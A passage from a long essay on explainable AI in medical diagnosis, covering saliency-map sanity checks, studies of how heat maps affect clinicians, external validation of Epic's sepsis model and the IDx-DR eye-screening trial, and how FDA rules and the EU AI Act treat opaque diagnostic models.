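The plain gradient and GradCAM maps changed, as they should. Two other methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps even when every weight was random. Adebayo and colleagues point out that these maps resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained model. A doctor might find such a map convincing if it neatly outlined the lungs, but she would learn almost nothing about the model from it.

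With integrated gradients, the map for a photograph of a bird still showed the bird's shape after the researchers had scrambled several groups of layers, but the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original. When the baseline is black, the formula multiplies by the image, so the image appears in the map regardless of what the model has learned.

Another test used networks trained on data with randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. For a handwritten zero, the Guided Backpropagation map of such a network still highlighted most of the digit. By analogy, a map that looks sensible on a scan might look much the same if the model had been trained on randomly assigned diagnoses.

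*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the scrambling test's results depend on the task. If an image contains one object on a blank background, almost any method will highlight the object, whether or not the network is trained. The researchers therefore combined several objects in one image and trained different networks to recognise different objects. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the relevant object and gave visibly different maps for a network with random weights.

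The reply weakens the case against Guided Backpropagation but does not show that the method's maps are reliable on X-rays. A hospital would need to run the test on its own model and images. Passing would be only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the model's weights and still highlight the wrong place.

### The dispute over approximate explanations

Babic, Gerke and colleagues set out the critics' case in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (*Science*, 2021). They say that post hoc explanations produce "ersatz understanding", because doctors believe they understand the model better than they do. Changing a few pixels can also produce a very different explanation for nearly the same image, and doctors may build a persuasive but false story around whichever explanation they see.

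They mainly mean methods like LIME, which approximate the black box, whereas gradient maps come from the model's own calculation. But a gradient describes only how the model's output changes when pixels change slightly, so a doctor who takes it as the reason for the diagnosis is still reading too much into it.

Babic and colleagues also worry that if regulators made explanations compulsory, developers might avoid the models that are hardest to approximate, which for images could mean giving up accuracy. They would prefer regulators to ask for trials that show how well a device works when its users operate it, at least for riskier devices. They make an exception for decisions about fairness, such as who gets a scarce dialysis machine, where they would accept a less accurate interpretable model so that everyone can see the rules in advance.

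In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion. They recommend thorough validation as a more direct way to get what people want from explanations, and advise against requiring explanations.

In a 2026 reply in the Hastings Center Report, Hatherley and colleagues defend approximate explanations by citing an experiment by Wang and Yin. In that experiment, explanations improved people's predictions of how changing the input would alter a model's output. A doctor who can make such predictions has some causal understanding of the model, even if she can't describe its calculation.

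They also think that explanations can help doctors justify decisions, particularly in combination with what Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, call institutional explanations. These cover things like who designed the system, why anyone should trust the designers and what they did to avoid bias. This is sensible, but the institutional explanations seem to provide most of the justification. A doctor who tells a patient that the model did well at three other hospitals gives him a reason to believe its prediction. Adding that the heat map highlighted his left lung gives him a further reason only if the map reflects what the model uses and the model is detecting the right thing there.

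The strongest support for their claim that explanations make doctors more accurate comes from an experiment by Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. In it, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. The researchers randomly assigned them to see either a model's score alone or the same score with a heat map:

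| Result | Score only | Score and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| X-rays with lesions detected | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| X-rays without lesions cleared | 68% | 77% |
| Correct predictions followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so the third row follows from the first two. The radiologists with heat maps did not find more lesions, but they raised fewer false alarms.

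Hatherley and colleagues write that the heat maps made experts more likely to follow accurate predictions and to overrule wrong ones. In a companion experiment, factory workers inspecting electronic products did overrule more wrong predictions with heat maps (96.9%) than without (86.4%). The radiologists overruled fewer wrong predictions with heat maps, though this difference may be due to chance.

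If it isn't, the heat maps simply made radiologists agree with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. That helps as long as the model is right often enough. With p as the share of predictions that are right, heat maps increase the share of correct decisions when:

9.7 × p > 6.9 × (1 − p)

In percentage points, 9.7 is the increase in how often doctors followed correct predictions, and 6.9 is the decrease in how often they overruled wrong ones. The inequality holds whenever p is above about 42%, as it would be for any model worth using. But it would fail for a group of patients whom the model usually gets wrong, and doctors most need a warning about those patients.

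Other experts have gained less from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% when they also had heat maps, but the last increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, so there is little reliable evidence for or against explanations.

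### Trust, agreement and correct decisions

An explanation can lead doctors to say they trust a model, to agree with it more often, or to make more accurate decisions. Studies often measure only one of these effects. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists many questionnaire items such as "Do you trust the AI assistance?" It also includes a study that instead inferred trust from how people's behaviour changed after the system made errors.

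Stated trust is the easiest outcome to measure and the least informative. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge an experiment by Eiband and others in which explanations with no real content produced about as much stated trust as genuine ones.

*Bridging the Trust Gap* (Yesmin, Shirmin and Bristy, 2026) asked 14 health professionals in Bangladesh about a model that estimates risk in pregnancy. They preferred an explanation that combined written rules with SHAP values in 71.4% of their responses, and in 54.8% they said they would trust the explanations in practice. But the study did not measure whether anyone made better decisions. According to SHAP, the model's most important input was a synthetic score for access to health care, which the researchers had added to the patients' records. A professional who trusted the explanation could therefore have been trusting a relationship that the researchers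 had introduced by accident.

Agreeing with advice is good only when the advice is right, so researchers have to count separately how often people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) did this with 46 physicians who answered clinical questions before and after seeing a language model's answer, which came with sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. Helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by almost five to one because the model was usually right.

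Cited sources can make a wrong answer more persuasive. Santa Clara University's *Beyond Explainability* describes a case in which Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, recommended a drug and cited a study in which it had worked. The drug was meant only for cancer that has reached the lymph nodes, and this patient's cancer had not. The essay treats this as an example of an explanation that disguises an error. Yet a cited study is easier to check than a heat map, because a doctor can look it up and see whether its patients resemble hers.

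In one study, clinicians' confidence changed considerably without clear evidence that they made better decisions. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that predicts death within a year for dialysis patients and premature birth for women expecting twins or more. The system shows the patient's risk over time, the factors that contributed most, and a summary written by a language model. Sixteen clinicians in kidney care and obstetrics, including nurses and medical students, each assessed five patients with the system and five without it.

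The clinicians' average confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 out of 5 when they used the system, a statistically significant increase. The researchers compared accuracy only for eight participants at one hospital, where it rose from 62.5% to 72.5%. Each participant judged five patients in each condition, so correct judgements rose from 25 to 29 out of 40, which could easily be chance. Without the system, the clinicians saw neither predictions nor explanations, so the study can't separate the effects of the two.

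The interviews are more informative about how clinicians react to particular explanations. One physician usually focused on albumin and potassium, but the system emphasised sodium and parathyroid hormone. She said this "opened up my thinking" and would lead her to check the literature. But a chief physician distrusted the system when it prioritised cystatin C, a blood marker of kidney function, in a way that contradicted what she knew. Another lost trust when the summary flagged a disease of the digestive system although the patient's record showed a value of zero for it.

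Zhu and colleagues conclude that disagreement with the model makes clinicians reconsider if the model's reasoning is plausible, but quickly destroys trust if it isn't. This describes the clinicians' reactions well but doesn't show that those reactions were right. The system takes its importance scores from attention weights, so the doubts about the attention analysis of the Parkinson's model apply here too. The cystatin C score could have been a poor explanation of a sound prediction.

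Experience may also matter, though the evidence conflicts. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites research by Gaube and others in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly. In Zhu's study, accuracy rose among the five senior clinicians and fell among the three junior ones, but these groups are too small to contradict Gaube. The same paper reports a study of X-ray explanations by Prinster and others. Radiologists were more accurate and more receptive to the model when the explanation pointed to features of the image in front of them than when it relied on typical examples. The explanations influenced their trust largely without their noticing, which is another reason not to rely on questionnaires.

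Hatherley and colleagues suggest reducing blind agreement by making doctors record their own judgement, or wait 30 seconds, before they see the model's answer. Recording a judgement first also lets a hospital count how often doctors abandon a correct diagnosis after seeing the model's answer.

### An implausible explanation from a model with a good record

Suppose a model is right about 90% of patients and a doctor about 75%. They disagree about whether a patient has pneumonia, and the heat map looks absurd to her. If their errors are independent, the odds that the model is the one who is right, before she considers the map, are:

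(0.90 × 0.25) / (0.10 × 0.75) = 3 to 1

How far the map should change these odds depends on how often absurd maps accompany right and wrong predictions:

new odds = 3 × (share of right predictions with absurd maps / share of wrong predictions with absurd maps)

If 20% of the model's right predictions and 40% of its wrong ones come with absurd maps, seeing one lowers the odds that the model is right to 1.5 to 1, and the clinician should still favour the model. If the shares are 5% and 60%, the odds become 4 to 1 in her favour. If the mapping method ignores the model's weights, the two shares will be about equal, and she should disregard the map.

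These shares are rarely known, and doctors probably overestimate the difference between them. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* warns that a doctor who already disagrees with a prediction is likely to find its explanation implausible, whether or not the prediction is right.

How a doctor should respond to an implausible explanation also depends on why it is implausible. An unfamiliar but possible factor, such as the emphasis on sodium, is a reason to look again at the patient and only weak evidence against the model. A summary that contradicts the patient's record is wrong, but the error may come from the language model that wrote it rather than from the prediction. The doctor should check whether the prediction used the correct data before dismissing it.

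A map that highlights bone, a metal letter or a chest tube is more serious because it casts doubt on the model's track record. If a model for collapsed lungs relies on the chest tube, its 90% is the wrong figure for a patient who doesn't have a tube yet. The doctor should ask how the model performs on patients without tubes. Until she knows, she has good reason to rely on her own reading of the X-ray or order another test.

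She sees too few maps to work out the two shares. A hospital could estimate them by asking doctors to mark predictions with implausible explanations before the diagnosis is certain, then checking how many of those predictions were right.

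## What regulators require before an unexplained prediction is used

Doctors often can't tell from an explanation that a model is faulty, so the checks a model must pass before they can use it are important. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, which normally include software that diagnoses disease. But in 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians, provided they can check the basis of the advice themselves.

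### The US exemption for advice that clinicians can check

The exemption is in section 360j of the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*. Software qualifies only if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an electrocardiograph.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses or a clinical guideline.
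3. It supports or advises a health professional rather than a patient.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she does not rely mainly on the software.

A model that fails a condition is still legal, but it is a device, so its developer generally has to show the FDA that it is safe and effective. A developer whose software uses ordinary medical records can therefore either give doctors reasons they can check or give the FDA evidence that the software works.

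Developers of models that read images or signals cannot obtain the exemption, even by explaining their models' predictions perfectly. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance on the exemption, lists software that detects atrial fibrillation from an ECG as a device. It also lists software that diagnoses "sleep apnea or other conditions" from the breathing patterns recorded by a sleep apnoea monitor, which comes close to describing the Parkinson's model. The FDA applies this exclusion broadly. It treats a single blood pressure reading as medical information, but the intervals between a few successive heartbeats as a pattern.

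A model that uses ordinary records can still need FDA review if widely accepted sources don't support the relevance of its inputs. Software that predicts heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can avoid review, but not if it also uses genetic variants whose relevance nobody has established. A model that depends on a newly discovered cue would therefore probably need review, even if doctors could see exactly how it used the cue.

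To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers tell doctors which patients the software is for, which data it needs, how they built and tested it, and whether any of the patient's data are missing. Most of this describes the model, but the FDA also wants doctors to have information about the particular patient. One of its examples is software, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, that suggests what to do after a mammogram. The FDA treats it as a device partly because the developer does not tell doctors which variables most influenced a recommendation.

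The guidance allows software that uses machine learning and lets developers propose their own ways of meeting the condition, but it does not settle whether an approximate explanation, such as a list of SHAP values, is enough. A lenient reading would accept the list together with a description of the training data and tests. A stricter reading would not, and it seems closer to the statute, because a doctor cannot review the basis of a recommendation by reading an explanation that may not match that basis. Babic and colleagues' warning about "ersatz understanding" applies here too.

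Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition, however simple it is, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. The FDA also worries about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which it says grows under time pressure. It therefore counts a sepsis alarm as a device, and the alarm would need FDA review even if it used a simple formula.

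The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a minor correction on 29 January. The 2022 version generally treated a risk score for a specific disease as a device function. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules when software gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It still intends to regulate software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours.

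The law firm Covington says in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the revision is not a fundamental move towards deregulation. That seems right for opaque models, since the conditions on signals and independent review remain. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA did not seek public comment beforehand, which they consider unusual for changes of this size.

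One weakness of the exemption is that developers decide for themselves whether their software qualifies, and the FDA may not learn of a mistake until the software is in use. The government can withdraw the exemption from software that is reasonably likely to cause serious harm, but it must first publish its evidence and a proposed order, and allow at least 30 days for comment.

### An eye test built around known lesions

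In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty. It examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes, and no doctor has to interpret them. Its developers designed it to look for the same lesions as an ophthalmologist:

1. One algorithm checks whether the photographs are good enough and, if not, asks the operator to take them again.
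2. Separate detectors look for bulges in tiny blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits.
3. Another algorithm combines their results and decides whether the patient has more than mild disease.

A detector may recognise bleeding in a way that nobody can explain, but an ophthalmologist can look at the same photograph and see whether there is any bleeding, and she knows why diabetes causes it. Training detectors on particular lesions also gives them less opportunity to learn a shortcut, such as the type of camera, although it does not rule one out.

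Abràmoff and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested the finished system prospectively on people with diabetes at primary care clinics. (A pivotal trial is the main study on which a regulator bases its decision.) They enrolled 900 people with no history of diabetic eye disease. An independent reading centre determined who had it, using wider photographs and scans that show swelling in the retina, so the system had to match a standard based on more information than it received. The researchers set targets for accuracy in advance:

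| Measure | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | above 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | above 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |
| Patients with usable photographs | not given in the abstract | 96.1% | 94.6–97.3% |

The specificity result is convincing. The sensitivity also exceeded its 85% target, but the confidence interval extends below 85%, so the true sensitivity could be lower. Of the 198 people with more than mild disease, the system would have missed about 25.

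In this group, 23.8% had the disease, so about 75% of positive results would be correct. If only 10% had it, 51% of positive results would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. That lower rate may be acceptable, because a positive result leads to an examination by an eye specialist rather than straight to treatment. The share of usable photographs also matters, as the failure in Thailand showed.

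The trial measured accuracy, not whether patients kept their sight. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes ACCESS, a later randomised trial in young people with diabetes, in which autonomous screening raised the share who completed their eye test to 100%. Completing the test does not by itself save sight, but doctors already know how to treat the disease it detects.

The system's maker tested it again after changing the equipment. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a 2023 prospective study of a version with a handheld camera, which takes one picture of each eye and covers less of the retina. The company paid for the study, and the FDA advised on its design. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies by the maker of a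 competing system, with over 1,200 patients in total. Companies can therefore run such studies, at least for a common disease with an agreed reference test.

### A sepsis model in use before outsiders had tested it

Epic Systems included a sepsis model in the patient-record software it supplies to many US hospitals. The model recalculated each patient's risk every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals were using it by 2021. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but independent researchers had published little about the model.

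Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). The AUC was 0.63. At a cut-off within the range Epic recommended, the results were:

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 |

The model's sensitivity was 33%, its specificity 83% and its positive predictive value 12%. It would have raised an alert for 18% of patients and missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. Only 183 of the patients it correctly flagged had not already received timely antibiotics, so doctors would have had to respond to about 38 alerts to find one such patient.

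Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to adjust the model before using it. A different cut-off could have reduced either the false alarms or the missed cases, but not both.

A 2024 study by Kamran and colleagues at the same university suggests that even this figure was too high. They found an AUC of 0.62 for scores calculated before patients met the definition of sepsis. When they also excluded scores from after doctors had begun testing or treating for sepsis, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The model seems to have relied heavily on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, much as the hip X-ray network could use signs that a doctor suspected a fracture.

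Doctors could have understood Epic's sepsis model, which was a form of logistic regression, but Epic treated the details as commercial property. According to the news site STAT, one input was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. A clinician who saw that input listed would have asked how the model could warn her about an infection she was already treating. Publishing the inputs could have exposed the problem early, and so could an independent test that counted only scores produced before treatment began. Epic released a new version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients.

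### How much evidence authorised devices have

An FDA-authorised device may not have had a trial like the one for IDx-DR, which needed evidence of its own because it was a new type of device. For most AI devices, the developer instead shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which often requires no new clinical trial.

Three groups of researchers have counted the studies behind authorised AI devices: Wu and colleagues (2021) in *How medical AI devices are evaluated*; Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024) in *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated*; and Windecker and colleagues (2025) in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*.

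| Study | Devices | With a prospective study | With a randomised trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 130 | 4 | not counted |
| Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues | 521 | 148 | 22 |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903 | 41 | 12 |

The increase in the number of devices is too small to explain the difference between the second and third counts. The researchers classified the studies differently. The public summaries are also often vague, so a device with no published study may have had one that only the FDA saw. But even in the most favourable count, only about 4% of devices had randomised trials. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues also found no published clinical validation for 226 of the 521 devices.

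Testing on old scans may be enough for software that measures a tumour's size, because a radiologist can check the measurement. It is much weaker evidence for a model that is said to detect something no radiologist can see, since nobody using the model would notice its errors. Windecker and colleagues found that fewer than a third of the reported clinical studies gave results by sex. For most devices, a hospital therefore can't tell from public documents whether the model works equally well for men and women.

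The FDA has not yet finalised its guidance on applications for AI devices, which it published as a draft in January 2025. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency hopes to do so within the coming fiscal year.

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI, whose possible inputs are too varied to test one by one. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the agency is considering an approach modelled on how doctors qualify. A device would first pass tests of its medical knowledge and safety, and its developer would then confirm that it works under realistic clinical conditions. Depending on the device, the evidence for that could range from old patient records to a randomised trial. The discussion paper doesn't commit the FDA to anything,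 but its main proposal is to test what a device can do rather than examine how it works.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

In the European Union, an AI model for diagnosis usually has to comply with two laws. One of them, the Medical Device Regulation (Regulation 2017/745), already applies and requires the manufacturer to evaluate clinical evidence for the model's intended purpose. For most diagnostic software, an independent organisation called a notified body has to check the manufacturer's work.

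The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) adds further duties for "high-risk" systems. Under Article 6, a medical device that contains AI is high-risk if it needs a check by a notified body, so most diagnostic models will qualify. Three articles matter most for opaque ones:

- Article 13 requires a system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital. The instructions must give its accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, describe any features that help to explain its output.
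- Article 14 requires human oversight. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias and disregard or override an output.
- Article 15 requires a level of accuracy and robustness appropriate to the system's purpose.

None of these articles bans opaque models or requires a reason for every prediction. Article 13 uses the word "interpret", and the more likely reading seems to be that a doctor can interpret a score of 0.8 if she knows which patients the manufacturer tested and how many of those with such a score were ill. The word could also mean that she must know why a patient received the score, but the phrase "where applicable" suggests that some systems may have no explanatory features. Courts have yet to decide. Under the first reading, the ECG models could go on the market if their instructions were good enough.

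Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions, but only for systems listed in Annex III. The list includes software that sorts emergency patients by urgency, but not diagnostic devices in general. A patient might therefore be entitled to an explanation of why software put him at the back of an emergency queue, but not of why another program said he had Parkinson's disease. Where Article 86 applies, the hospital has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which may not require an account of the model's calculation.

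When a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects someone, EU data protection law gives that person a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. In a 2025 case about credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice held that handing over a complex formula does not satisfy this right. An autonomous eye test might fall under the rule, but a score that a doctor genuinely weighs against other evidence probably would not.

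The AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation 2026/1744), postponed them. According to the law firm CMS, they will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028. The date for the Annex III systems is 2 December 2027. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026.

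According to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a system already on the market when the new duties take effect is subject to them only if its design later changes substantially, and the law does not define "substantially". A manufacturer could therefore avoid the duties indefinitely by leaving an old model unchanged, even if it had become less accurate over the years.

The relationship between the two laws may also have changed by then. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making the device rules the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). Articles 13 and 14 would then apply to diagnostic models only as far as legislators carry them over into the device rules.

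### Performance, information and reasons

The rules differ in what they accept as enough:

| Rule | Evidence of performance | Information for users | Reasons for a single result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption | The developer describes its tests, without FDA review | Purpose, inputs, data and limits | The doctor must be able to review the basis |
| FDA device review | Required, though often from old records | Labelling | No general requirement |
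| EU device law | Clinical evaluation, usually with outside checks | Instructions for use | No general requirement |
| EU AI Act, for devices from August 2028 | Accuracy suited to the purpose | Detailed instructions and support for human oversight | Only where the system has features for this |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Covered by the Act's other articles | Covered by the Act's other articles | An affected person can ask for an explanation |

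The US exemption has the strictest requirement that software give reasons for its advice, although it requires the least independent evidence. This makes sense if doctors check the advice, as they might when software quotes a guideline, but it works badly if inaccurate reasons persuade them. FDA review, by contrast, can admit an opaque model based on its performance in old records where its shortcuts still work. Neither system routinely requires the prospective trials with patient outcomes that London wants.

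Regulators could catch some shortcuts without asking how a model works, because they assess a device for a stated purpose and group of patients. If a company wanted to sell the breathing model for finding Parkinson's disease in people without a diagnosis, a regulator could require a study of such people. That study would show whether the model had merely learned to detect Parkinson's drugs.
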